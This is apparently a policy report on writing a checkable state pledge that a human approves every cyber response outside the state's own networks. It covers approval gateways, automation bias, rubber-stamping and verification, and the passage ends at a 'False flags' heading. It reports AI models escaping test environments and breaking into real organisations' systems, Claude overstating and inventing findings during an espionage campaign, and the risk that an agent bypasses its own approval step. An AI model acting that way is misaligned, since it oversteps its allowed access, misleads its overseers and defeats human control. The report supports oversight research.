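# Making state pledges of human approval for external cyber responses credible and checkable

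## What the pledge promises and why states might make it

When hackers attack a country's power stations or banks over the internet, its government can repair the damage and also remotely disable the foreign computers that the attack came from. Until recently, people carried out almost every step of such a counter-strike. AI agents, programs that plan and act towards a goal without step-by-step direction, can now do much of the work. In principle, an agent could detect an attack, pick a target and hit it before anyone on duty had read the alert. A government that worries about this, or wants to reassure other governments, might promise that a human will approve every counter-strike.

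### Terms and a running example

That promise is an approval pledge, in which a state undertakes that a human will approve each cyber response it makes outside its own networks. A state's own networks are the computers its government runs, plus others it has authority to defend, such as a power company's control systems. The boundary of these networks is unclear. *Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026) recounts that Ukraine moved critical government data into commercial clouds abroad around the time of Russia's 2022 invasion. A ministry's database in a foreign data centre is arguably still part of Ukraine's own networks, even though the machines around it are not.

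An external cyber response is an action taken in reaction to a cyberattack against computers outside the defender's own networks, such as knocking an attacker's server in another country offline. Blocking hostile traffic at home doesn't count, even if it affects a neighbour, because the defender is acting only on its own equipment.

Human approval means that, before a response has effects, an identified, accountable person decides to let that particular response go ahead. Pre-authorisation is looser because a person approves a class of responses in advance, and software may then launch any of them without further approval. Whether a pledge should count this as approval is a matter of wording. People debating military AI make a related distinction between having a human in the loop, where nothing happens until a person says yes, and having a human on the loop, where the system acts unless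 a person stops it.

This report uses one example throughout. Hostile commands begin to reach State A's power grid from servers in State C. Someone has rented the servers from an ordinary hosting company. A suspects State B but cannot prove it, and C's government knows nothing about the attack. A's defence software can disable the servers in C.

### From alarm to effect

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes an attack much like the one on State A. In its scenario, software detects malicious commands aimed at protection relays, the devices that cut off a power line when they sense a fault. Within milliseconds, the software isolates part of the network, reroutes control traffic and blocks suspicious outside sources. When people have to approve such steps, escalation takes minutes to hours. The scenario is stylised, and the paper emphasises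 that most real systems still work under tight rules and human oversight.

It also stops at the edge of the defender's network. Reaching the servers in C takes several more steps, and at most of them A has a chance to ask someone for approval.

| Step | What happens in the example | What a person could decide | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sensors flag hostile commands on A's grid | Little, at this speed | Milliseconds, though the intruder may have arrived months earlier |
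| Containment at home | Software isolates a substation and blocks traffic | Whether to cut it off; the pledge does not apply | Milliseconds |
| Tracing | Logs lead to the servers in C; analysts look for whoever rented them | Whether the evidence holds up | Seconds to find an address, days to months to find a culprit |
| Target choice | Software proposes disabling the servers | Who else uses them, and whether a call to C would do instead | Milliseconds for software, minutes to hours for staff |
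| Approval | An official lets the response go ahead or refuses | Yes or no: this is the step the pledge protects | Minutes to hours |
| Launch and effect | A's tools shut the servers down | Whether to abort, if there is still time | Seconds if A already has a way in, days or longer if not |

The figures of milliseconds for containment and minutes to hours for approval are based on Yazdinejad and colleagues, who were considering a utility's defences. The other times are order-of-magnitude estimates and vary considerably from case to case.

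How much the pledge delays A's response depends on what A wants to know before it acts. Attribution, which means working out and being able to show who carried out a cyber operation, is usually the slowest step. If A insists on it, an hour for approval hardly matters. But software can strike with only an address, and if A is content with that, the wait for an official becomes the longest delay.

The case in the last row of the table is also a problem for supervision on the loop. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that nobody has really authorised an action if the system completes it too quickly for the supervisor to step in. The commander then has to answer for a result he or she never chose. If A's tool can shut down a server in two seconds, an officer with a stop button provides little protection.

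### The case for asking first

The simplest reason for the pledge is that A may be about to hit the wrong target. Tracing an attack to a rented server identifies the machine but not who controlled it, and Baldoni points out that governments use proxies and false-flag operations to hide their part in attacks. It is also possible that nobody ordered the attack. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* (2026) describes a widely reported incident in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI models under test broke out of their closed environment and breached outside companies while pursuing a narrow evaluation task. If an agent of B's did the same, A would be responding to an accident. Baldoni therefore wants investigators to establish whether harmful behaviour was a deliberate order, an agent's unexpected initiative, or the result of a malfunction or hijacking, which takes time.

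A's own tools may make matters worse. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) warn in *When AI Agents Attack* that attribution is becoming more susceptible to machine-generated false signals and hallucinations, especially where agents work without direct oversight. An official can be fooled too, but can also decide to wait, or phone the hosting company in C and ask it to disconnect its customer.

The second reason is the risk to C, which has attacked nobody. The servers may carry other customers' business alongside the attacker's tools, so a clinic's booking system could go down with them. C might also reasonably regard A's intrusion as an attack on itself. In the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a transcript from the UN's new standing forum on cyber security, the International Committee of the Red Cross voices concern that AI in cyber operations will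 bring indiscriminate attacks, incidental civilian harm and uncontrolled escalation.

Escalation is the most serious of the dangers and the least tested. If B's defences are also automatic and B runs something of its own on those servers, B's software could treat A's strike as a new attack and respond. A's software would respond in turn, and several rounds could pass before either government knew about the exchange. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, the window for diplomacy shrinks from hours to milliseconds when AI reacts to AI.

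Some historical support for this worry comes from Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, by researchers who coined the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" for systems that could run whole campaigns alone. They observe that decades of offensive cyber operations between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, partly because human operators could pause, redirect or abort them. It may also be because most of those operations were espionage, which states tend to tolerate. The researchers consider a slide into nuclear crisis improbable but very damaging. They think a ban on such agents is unlikely to succeed, and propose that the United States require executive-level authorisation and a documented risk assessment for high-risk offensive operations, which is close to the approval pledge.

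### The case against

Critics first object that human approval slows the response. Another contributor to The Cipher Brief argues that as long as a human makes the decision, the whole cycle runs at human speed, however fast the software around it. The contributor cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it. That interval fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker's projections put it under an hour by the end of 2026 and under a minute by 2028.

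These figures show that defenders must patch their own systems faster, which the pledge does not restrict. A state that has made the pledge may automate its patching as far as it likes, and may also automate the isolation of the substation that has to be cut off within milliseconds. Senior officers want more automation. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said that if AI only augmented people, "we're going to be more behind than we believe." He was speaking at an April 2026 exercise with technology companies on defending the US Army's own networks. Baldoni makes the same distinction the pledge would, arguing that governments should pre-authorise limited defensive actions but that entering the infrastructure of an adversary or a third country needs government authorisation.

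Requiring human approval still has a drawback. If the servers in C are steering malicious code already inside A's grid, or are attacking a dozen utilities at once, shutting them down may be the only quick way to stop the damage. An hour's wait for approval could mean an hour of blackout. The critics do not show how often a strike abroad would succeed where blocking at home had failed.

The fear about rivals is harder to dismiss. B may never make the pledge, or may make it and secretly let its software act without human approval, and A would have trouble telling. The article in The Cipher Brief says adversaries "may not accept the same ceiling" and names no state that has removed the human, but planners still have to prepare for one that does. The objection is strongest if A pledges only to get the same restraint from B, because A's interest in not hitting a clinic in C doesn't depend on what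 B does.

Another objection is that approval can become a formality. The same article cites press reports on the Israeli military's Lavender system, whose operators approved AI-generated targets in Gaza faster than they could assess them. It also cites Microsoft's "digital escorts", Americans who entered changes to government cloud systems on behalf of more skilled engineers in China and often did not understand what they were entering. A state that treats approval this way accepts the delay without gaining any safety. The article proposes slowing the system or narrowing its task until review is real, or admitting that the machine decides. The objection therefore applies more to careless approval than to the pledge itself. Responses abroad are riskier and mostly less urgent, so the case for requiring approval first looks stronger there.

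### Where things stand in late 2026

US policy is moving towards more autonomy. The White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published in March, commits the administration to adopting agentic AI "in ways that securely scale network defense and disruption." The strategy does not define disruption, but it also refers to disrupting adversary networks and defeating adversaries before they breach American ones, which suggests action outside US systems. It does not address human approval. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes that a promised action plan did not appear with the strategy, and lists among the open questions how officials would identify and approve targets for private companies.

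In August, a presidential memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), allowed vetted companies to spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups on the US government's behalf. An official from the Department of Justice and another from the Department of Homeland Security must review each "operations package" and approve it in writing before the company acts. Of the published government cyber rules found so far, this is the closest to the approval pledge, but it still falls short of it. It binds contractors but not the armed forces. It excludes groups that a foreign government wholly directs, although officials must presume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. As *AI-Cyber Operations* points out, it does not rule out AI agents, so approval of one package might cover a long series of actions that software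 chooses for itself. It is also an internal instruction that the president can change, rather than a promise to other states.

The military's position is less settled. In August 2026 Eubank told a conference that "humans are all responsible for risk" and that the Army had not let any agents assume risk on their own, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*. He was describing the Army's practice at the time. At the same conference, DefenseScoop also reported, the Army's principal cyber adviser spoke of agents that would respond together with a human operator "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously." Two months later Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, disclosed documents on an early-stage Army programme, ECHOTRIBBLE, for agents that would navigate networks by themselves and "neutralize" targets. The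 documents went to potential contractors and describe what the Army wants, so they don't show that it has such agents.

No general US rule on autonomous weapons requires human approval for external cyber responses. The Department of Defense's January 2023 directive on such weapons expressly excludes cyberspace capabilities. Even for physical weapons, the directive does not require a human in the loop at the tactical level, according to a War on the Rocks article by a participant in its revision.

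Other states are experimenting too. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be Chinese state-sponsored had used its Claude model against roughly thirty targets, and that the AI had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation. Csernatoni and Pawlak add that APT28, a Russian government-backed group, attacked Ukrainian targets with a tool that queried a language model, and that Google caught state-sponsored actors from China, Iran and North Korea misusing its Gemini assistant. *AI-Cyber Operations* covers two less certain cases from 2026: an agent-driven attack on Taiwan's government that investigators suspect was China-linked, and press reports that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive work. Australia plans "AI-supported offensive and defensive cyber capabilities," according to the Australian Army Research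 Centre. These operations show that states have the tools, but none is known to have been a response to an attack, so it remains unclear whether any state lets software strike back without human approval.

No state appears to have made the approval pledge itself, though such a promise could sit in a speech or doctrine paper that few outsiders have read. Existing commitments are either broader or about other weapons. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025), from HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, cites several general undertakings on human oversight of military AI, including a US-led declaration that senior officials should oversee its development and deployment. A 2022 commitment by the United States, Britain and France to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons is closer in form to the approval pledge. However, the Arms Control Association's *“Human in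 the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* finds no agreed definitions behind such nuclear promises, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to enforce them. The discussion has barely begun for cyber operations. In July 2026 the ICRC, the Red Cross committee that spoke at the UN forum, was still asking states to consider whether increasingly autonomous capabilities need additional limits.

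### Why a promise alone is not enough

If A made the pledge tomorrow, B and C would have good reason to doubt it. A plans its responses in secret, and showing outsiders how it approves them could expose its tools and targets. If a server in C is disabled, C may be unable to show who did it, let alone whether a person approved it first. Outside inspectors also could not test A's software conclusively, because they could neither confirm that the code they saw was the code in use nor foresee everything it might do.

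Secrecy, attribution and untestable software all hinder verification, which means gathering evidence that a state is keeping its promise and that others can rely on. A has some ways around these obstacles. It can write the pledge into its declaratory policy, its public statements of how it will and will not act. It can also agree with B on confidence-building measures (CBMs), which are practical steps, such as exchanging information, to reduce misunderstanding between states. One common CBM is for each state to name a point of contact, an official or office that takes other states' messages about cyber incidents, so that C knows whom to contact when its servers fail.

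A can also keep evidence without publishing it. It can write down each approval, keep the document secret, and deposit the document's hash with others. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, and nobody can rebuild the file from it. This gives A a sealed record, in which others could detect any later alteration. After a disputed strike on the servers in C, A could open that record to an incident review, which would examine what happened, who or what decided it, and whether A broke its promise.

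## Wording that can be tested

Suppose State A promises to "keep humans in control" of its cyber responses, and its software then disables servers in State C without anyone approving the action. C says A broke its promise. A replies that an officer switched the system on, engineers wrote its rules and a supervisor could have stopped it. The two governments can agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether A kept its promise, so no evidence could settle the dispute.

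"In the loop" sounds stricter but has the same weakness. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), the US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli points out that the phrase sets no standard for what the human must do, and that whether a human is in the loop depends on how one defines the process. He gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but is only supervising, or "on the loop", if the process is managing the speed. After a disputed strike, A could define the process so that a human counted as in the loop.

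In a similar case recounted by HCSS, a UN panel reported in 2021 that the Kargu-2, an armed drone, had attacked militias in Libya without human supervision. The manufacturer replied that an operator performs every mission, in line with the "Man-in-the-Loop principle", although it had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes".

A pledge to keep humans in control of cyber operations rules out little, because on most readings even the AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 would have satisfied it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), people chose the targets and later made decisions before the AI moved from reconnaissance to breaking in, before it used stolen credentials to go deeper, and before it took data out. In one typical sequence, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human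 for two to ten minutes, and in another, the AI worked for two to six hours and the human for five to twenty minutes.

### Tracking, tracing and a score

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control, which *Meaningful human control* (2021) connects to an older theory of free will and moral responsibility. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to change with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. If a clinic uses the server in C, that is a reason not to disable it, and the software should hold back. The second, tracing, requires at least one person in the chain of design or use who understands what the system can do and can properly bear moral responsibility for it.

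Neither condition requires anyone to approve a particular strike. Software that reliably spared clinics might satisfy tracking without anyone approving its strikes, and the official who deployed it a year ago might satisfy tracing. Tracking is also hard to observe. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a system can follow a person's immediate intention perfectly and still fail the wider purpose. An official who wants to protect the grid without hurting anyone in C may order the software to disable a server, and the software may do so and take the clinic down. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that tracing gets harder when several people and subsystems contribute to the result. At A, those people might be an engineer, an analyst and a commander, each of whom could blame the others.

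Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, turn the account into a compliance measure for cyber operations. They give a system marks from 0 to 1 on five questions: how well the state understands it, whether the state can list its targets in advance, whether someone can override it, how much time there is to step in, and whether outsiders can audit it afterwards. The score is a weighted sum:

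Score = 0.25 × Understand + 0.25 × Predict + 0.30 × Override + 0.10 × Time + 0.10 × Audit

The system has to reach a threshold that rises with the danger to civilians:

Threshold = 0.70 × p + 0.30 × (1 − 1/R)

Here p is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. With R set at 15, the threshold is 0.875 when p is 0.85, and 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian. Eleven operations that governments or security companies have attributed to states, including Stuxnet and NotPetya, scored between 0.19 and 0.66. An imaginary, well-governed defensive system scored 0.91. Three separate instances of a language model applied the same criteria and also failed all eleven operations, but they gave the imaginary system only 0.80 to 0.82, below the threshold. Nayak and colleagues report this result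 and call their weights illustrative.

The score is not a suitable test of the approval pledge. It applies only to systems that act without a human authorising each engagement, and the pledge forbids A to use those systems abroad. The imaginary system that passed was barred from disrupting anything outside its own state's networks, so it could not have carried out the strike on C. A weighted sum can also hide a serious failure. A system with full marks elsewhere but only 0.60 for override scores 0.88, which passes when p is 0.85. The criteria behind the marks are more useful. It is a matter of fact whether A listed its targets beforehand, and whether a log of each action survived for outsiders to review.

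### Choosing the terms

A testable pledge needs more terms of that kind, starting with who approves. "A human" could mean whoever is on shift, so A should publish a short list of posts whose holders may approve. A minister is clearly accountable but may be asleep or on a plane, while a junior watch officer can answer in minutes but may not feel able to refuse a general. A reasonable compromise is a senior official outside the unit that runs the software, with deputies so that someone is always on duty. The US programme for private operators likewise specifies which departments' officials must sign.

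The unit of approval can be too small or too large. If A's official has to approve every command, the official will soon do so by reflex. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The software blog Hyrax adds that they reject 39 per cent of its plans, and infers that people read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. This suggests that the official should approve each operation as a whole, defined as a listed set of computers and a stated way of disabling them.

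Letting officials approve a whole class of operations, by contrast, is too permissive. If an official signs an order in January covering "any server that attacks our grid", A can say in December that a human approved every strike. A could then comply with the wording of the pledge while its software made all the decisions. Some experimental evidence suggests that advance rules also stop fewer mistakes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who wrote rules for an AI agent in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who decided case by case. The initial sample had 94 participants, only 16 of whom wrote rules, and the study did not concern military operations. Even those who decided case by case approved 40 per cent of the overreaching actions put to them.

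Approvals also go out of date. A server that an attacker rents on Monday may belong to a clinic by Thursday. A 24-hour limit is arbitrary, but anyone with the record can check whether it was met. The limit applies only to the decision to strike, so A can still prepare well ahead. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, argues that states may have to take some precautions before an attack, such as mapping an adversary's network, because there will be no time afterwards.

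It is harder to specify what the official must have seen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. The command "Disable server 12" looks the same whether or not a clinic depends on that server. The official therefore needs to see the target, the evidence, the expected effects and who else might suffer. A summary written by the software is not enough, and the official should be able to open the underlying logs. Anthropic found that in the 2025 campaign Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have credentials that did not work. The approval must also be tied to the exact operation, since the software may carry out a different action from the one the person approved.

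The pledge then has to define "external". In *Active Cyber Defense*, Herpig (2023) divides cyberspace into a state's own space, its allies', its adversaries' and that of uninvolved third parties. He advises governments to concentrate on their own space, talk to allies before acting in theirs, and try to stay out of third parties'. The pledge only needs to distinguish A's own networks from everyone else's, but rented cloud servers make that harder. A workable rule is that a virtual server A rents in C is A's own as far as the rental contract gives A control, while the physical machine it runs on and the other customers on that machine are external. An ally's network stays external even if the ally invites A in. The invitation may make the operation lawful, but A's software could still break something there.

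A pledge needs a separate term for contractors and proxies because the general law leaves room for evasion. Nayak and colleagues explain that a state is responsible for whatever its own organs do, including through software. For outside groups, the International Court of Justice requires "effective control", and it has held that paying and equipping a group and even selecting its targets does not meet that standard. A pledge that used the same test would let A pass C's server addresses to friendly hackers and deny responsibility. The pledge should therefore cover anyone A pays, asks or supplies with targets for a response.

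An emergency exception would weaken the pledge, because A alone would decide what counted as an emergency, and almost any attack that tempted it to strike automatically would qualify. A may sincerely want an exception for an attack that shuts down a dozen utilities, but it would do better to make approval fast, by keeping an official on duty and accepting a typed "yes" as written approval. The risk is that the official can't be reached and A misses a strike that would have worked. A state that can't accept that risk should publish a narrow exception in advance, so that others can at least see how much the pledge leaves out.

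Finally, an unapproved strike should count as a breach whatever caused it, including software that acts outside its orders. A can explain the cause afterwards. Nayak and colleagues draft a treaty rule under which a state would not be responsible for harm caused by such software if the system had also scored above their threshold. That rule may be sensible for deciding who pays compensation, but it would create a large loophole in an approval pledge, because A could describe any unapproved strike as a malfunction.

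### A model clause

Put together, these choices give a clause of 60 words:

> In response to a cyberattack, State A will not alter or disrupt any computer outside its own networks until a listed official has reviewed the operation's targets, evidence, expected effects and risk to bystanders, and approved it in writing. Approval lapses after 24 hours. This pledge applies in emergencies and binds contractors and proxies. Unapproved action by State A's software breaches the pledge.

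An annex would list the posts and define "own networks", "operation" and "proxies" as above. Five awkward cases show how the clause works.

| What happens | Has A kept the clause? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every morning an official approves disabling forty of B's servers "if they attack". One does, and A's software disables it. | No | The official cannot have reviewed evidence of an attack that had not yet happened. |
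| An official approves disabling one server in C. The attacker moves to another, and A's software follows on its own initiative. | Only for the first server | Nobody reviewed the second target. |
| B's malware enters a virtual server that A's health ministry rents in C. A's software wipes it, then disables another customer's server that the malware came from. | Only for the rented server | The other customer's server is external. |
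| A's intelligence service gives the addresses of servers in C to volunteer hackers and asks them to disable them. No official approves. | No | The request makes the hackers A's proxies. |
| An official reviews everything and approves, but B has planted false logs and the strike takes down a clinic in C. | Yes | A promised that a person would decide, and a person can be wrong. |

C may find the last answer hard to accept. C could still have a legal claim against A for the damage, but A did not promise in its approval pledge to hit the right server.

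The clause's opening words, "In response to a cyberattack", leave a loophole. A could disable B's servers and claim that it had planned the operation for months and that it had nothing to do with the attack on its grid. The annex could close the most obvious form of this loophole by treating any disruption of a computer used against A in the previous 30 days as a response. The clause also excludes spying that changes nothing on the target computer, partly because few states would sign it otherwise. The clause only defines a breach, so showing that an official approved a response, and when, requires records that A cannot alter without detection.

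### Approval in name only

"After reviewing" is the easiest phrase in the clause to abuse, because an official can open the file, glance at it and sign. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that this is already the main failure in AI-assisted targeting. In their account, the United States and Israel both give a human formal power to veto each target, but real control is improbable because of institutional incentives, opaque systems and automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The evidence about particular systems is disputed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think early reports that operators of Israel's Lavender had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, and attribute its results to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If so, the important human decision came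 earlier, when someone set the rule for a whole class of targets.

Experiments give some idea of how often people defer to a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person made ten identifications, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered advice, which could be right or wrong, and the person could change their answer. The probability of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. This suggests that a little familiarity with AI can make people more deferential, though these are not error rates, because switching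 was sometimes correct.

The 2026 study gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In rounds where the correct answer could be checked by eye, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those where the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. For trials where the AI was wrong, the researchers' statistical model predicts rates of about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice in roughly 45 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain why the cadets did better, though they can't prove it.

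These results are mildly encouraging for A, but everyone in the experiments committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. When approving a strike, A's official would normally see the software's proposal first and have no independent view to defend, which could well make deference more common.

Human approval becomes less reliable with repetition. In a test of Claude Code that Hyrax describes, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts, while an automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent throughout. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. None of these people were approving cyber strikes. The closest comparison is with staff of security operations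 centres, who watch company networks for intrusions. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), they ranked over-reliance on AI as a greater worry than AI hallucinations, but a controlled test of analysts under time pressure was left for future work.

A can write some protection into the annex by capping the number of operations an official may approve in a shift, setting a minimum time with the file open, and requiring a reason in the official's own words. Refusing should take no more effort than approving. A reviewer can't see whether an official was thinking, but can see from the record that the official approved sixty operations in an hour. The cap also guards against deliberate attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Google DeepMind expects attackers to try to wear reviewers down or feed them harmless-looking summaries. The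 classifier's success suggests that A could also run a separate program that can block a strike but not launch one, which is close to Margulies's proposal that a second system monitor the first.

### What precise wording gives away

Precise wording also gives B information it could exploit. B would learn that A's software can't strike abroad without an official's approval, that each approval covers only listed targets, and that an attacker who keeps changing servers will force A to seek approval again. B might attack at three in the morning, or send many small attacks to keep the official busy. Margulies warns that overly strict limits on a victim's response reward whoever strikes first.

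It is true that A will sometimes be too late against an attacker who moves to new servers every few minutes. But disabling rented servers does little lasting harm to someone who can replace them that quickly, and A can still make its defences at home as fast and automatic as it likes. Approval also need not take long. The operators in the 2025 campaign spent minutes on decisions that followed hours of machine work, although, unlike a defender, they could choose when to make them.

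B also learns less from the clause than it might seem. B learns that someone must approve, but not how quickly the official usually answers, how much evidence is enough or what tools A has. A can keep the staffing of the duty desk and the cap on approvals in a confidential part of the annex. Whether more vagueness would also deter B is a separate question. Published exceptions would be much more useful to an attacker. If A announced that its software could strike without approval once three power companies were down, B would know that it could disable two without triggering an unapproved strike.

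## What outsiders can tell without the state's help

The model clause defines a breach, but B and C still have to find out whether A has committed one. A could help them by keeping records that others can check. If it refuses, or if nobody trusts its records, they have to rely on evidence they can gather without its help.

### Why inspecting the software does not work

Arms inspectors usually look for something physical. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts. Nuclear inspectors can also measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical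 trace separating permitted computations from prohibited ones.

The approval pledge is especially hard to inspect because it concerns only one step in the process. A's software finds the server in C, picks a tool and prepares the strike in the same way whether or not it then waits for an official, and the difference may be one line in a settings file. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) considered weapons that find and track targets by themselves but need a human's signal to fire. They warned that making such weapons fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch, and judged it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option.

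Inspectors who find the approval step switched on learn little about whether it will stay on. The state can change the setting or install an update as soon as they leave, and it can keep a second copy of the software that they never see. Even when the step is on, the software records only that a "yes" came from an official's account, and a script could have entered it.

Inspection could also make many of A's cyber tools useless, whereas a missile still works after an inspector has counted it. Many cyber tools depend on a flaw that the target hasn't noticed, so if A showed B's inspectors the code, B could repair the flaw.

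An AI agent that can break into foreign networks might also find a way around its own approval step. OpenAI models did something similar in 2026 when they escaped from a test environment. Inspectors would have to predict that A's agent would never bypass approval, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that methods for reading a model's inner workings cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

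### What carries over from inspecting drones

Mittelsteadt (2021) looked for a way around the secrecy problem in *AI Verification*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The study covers only machines such as military drones. Because a drone consists of many subsystems, inspectors could check that a human decides when it fires by examining the weapons subsystem and leaving the rest closed. They would trace where the firing command comes from. If it can come from a closed part of the drone, they have to assume that an AI could send it. A checkpoint, a short piece of code that every command to the weapon must pass through, would make the inspection easier because it could reject a "fire" order from anywhere but a human's console.

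A could build something similar. Every strike abroad would pass through one gateway, which would block anything that lacked a listed official's signed approval. Inspectors could read the gateway's code without seeing the tools behind it. This is the most useful part of the CSET proposal for the pledge, but it has a serious gap because a cyber tool, unlike a weapon fixed to a drone, can be launched from any computer with an internet connection. A could show inspectors a flawless gateway at its cyber headquarters and launch unapproved strikes from a rented server elsewhere.

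Mittelsteadt also suggests looking for AI chips, since a weapons subsystem that neither contains nor connects to one is probably not under AI control, but concedes that ordinary processors can run AI too, usually more slowly. The test is close to useless for cyber tools, because the computer that launches a strike can query a model in a distant data centre, as the APT28 tool used against Ukraine did. A script with no AI can also break the pledge. Monitoring a military's total computing power would not help much either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

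The study's anti-tamper proposals are meant to catch changes made after an inspection. Inspectors could hash the approved code and compare the result with a later hash, or a device on the drone could broadcast new hashes from time to time. This would suit A's gateway, whose code and settings should rarely change. It is less suited to the tools behind the gateway, which A's engineers have to rewrite whenever a target repairs a flaw. A new hash would show that the code had changed, but not how.

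Another option is obfuscation, which scrambles code so that it still runs but people can't read it. A could then show its code without revealing how it works. However, Mittelsteadt reports that the best techniques at the time took only about a day to crack. A third option is a sensor that learns a computer's normal electromagnetic emissions and raises an alarm when they change. Researchers detected malware this way more than 99 per cent of the time, but a cyber unit's computers constantly run new programs and may have no stable pattern to learn.

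All these measures need A's consent, which A can withdraw. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses devices that would check what AI chips are doing. It acknowledges that if the devices only verify, a state could stop the verification and break its commitment at any time.

Mittelsteadt takes a standard for good verification from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who wanted to detect a significant violation early enough to deny the violator any benefit from it. Verification of the pledge can't meet that standard, because an unapproved strike may be over in seconds. Mittelsteadt's second aim, to leave a potential cheat unsure whether it would escape discovery, is more realistic. Whether A would be unsure depends on what others could find out after a strike.

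### Noticed, traced and unapproved

C would need three findings to show that A had broken its pledge. Someone has to notice the operation, since a dead server may look like an ordinary fault. Investigators then have to trace the operation to A. Finally, they have to show that no listed official approved it, which attribution in the usual sense doesn't cover.

Some invented figures illustrate how the odds shrink. Say there is a 60 per cent chance that someone notices an unapproved strike, a 50 per cent chance that investigators trace a noticed strike to A, and a 20 per cent chance that they can show a traced strike lacked approval. The chance of all three is:

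0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06

On these figures, outsiders would catch A in only 6 per cent of its unapproved strikes. Noticing every strike would alone raise that to 10 per cent, and perfect tracing would alone raise it to 12 per cent. Perfect evidence about whether a human approved the strike would raise it to 30 per cent, so better evidence would help most there.

A state that cheats habitually is more likely to be exposed. If each strike carried an independent 6 per cent chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure would pass 50 per cent at the twelfth strike. Assuming independence overstates this chance, though, because a method that hid the first strike would probably hide the second.

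Nobody has measured these probabilities for states, but the accidental intrusions by AI companies in 2026 give a rough idea of the first two. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, noticed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to a timeline by the software developer Willison (2026), Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July without knowing which language model was behind it, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the agent was its own. That prompted Anthropic to carry out a similar review. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. The State of AI reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs, that the intrusions dated back to April, and that two of the three organisations had not noticed.

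So two of the four victims missed the intrusion, and in all four cases the public learned who was responsible from the company whose models had done it. A state would have much less reason to admit responsibility. But a server that stops working attracts more attention than an intruder who leaves it running, so C might be more likely to notice than these victims were. C would then have to work out exactly what had happened. OpenAI (2026) brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check what its models had done in its own network and in Hugging Face's. Investigators in C could examine only C's network, not the one the operation came from.

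### False flags

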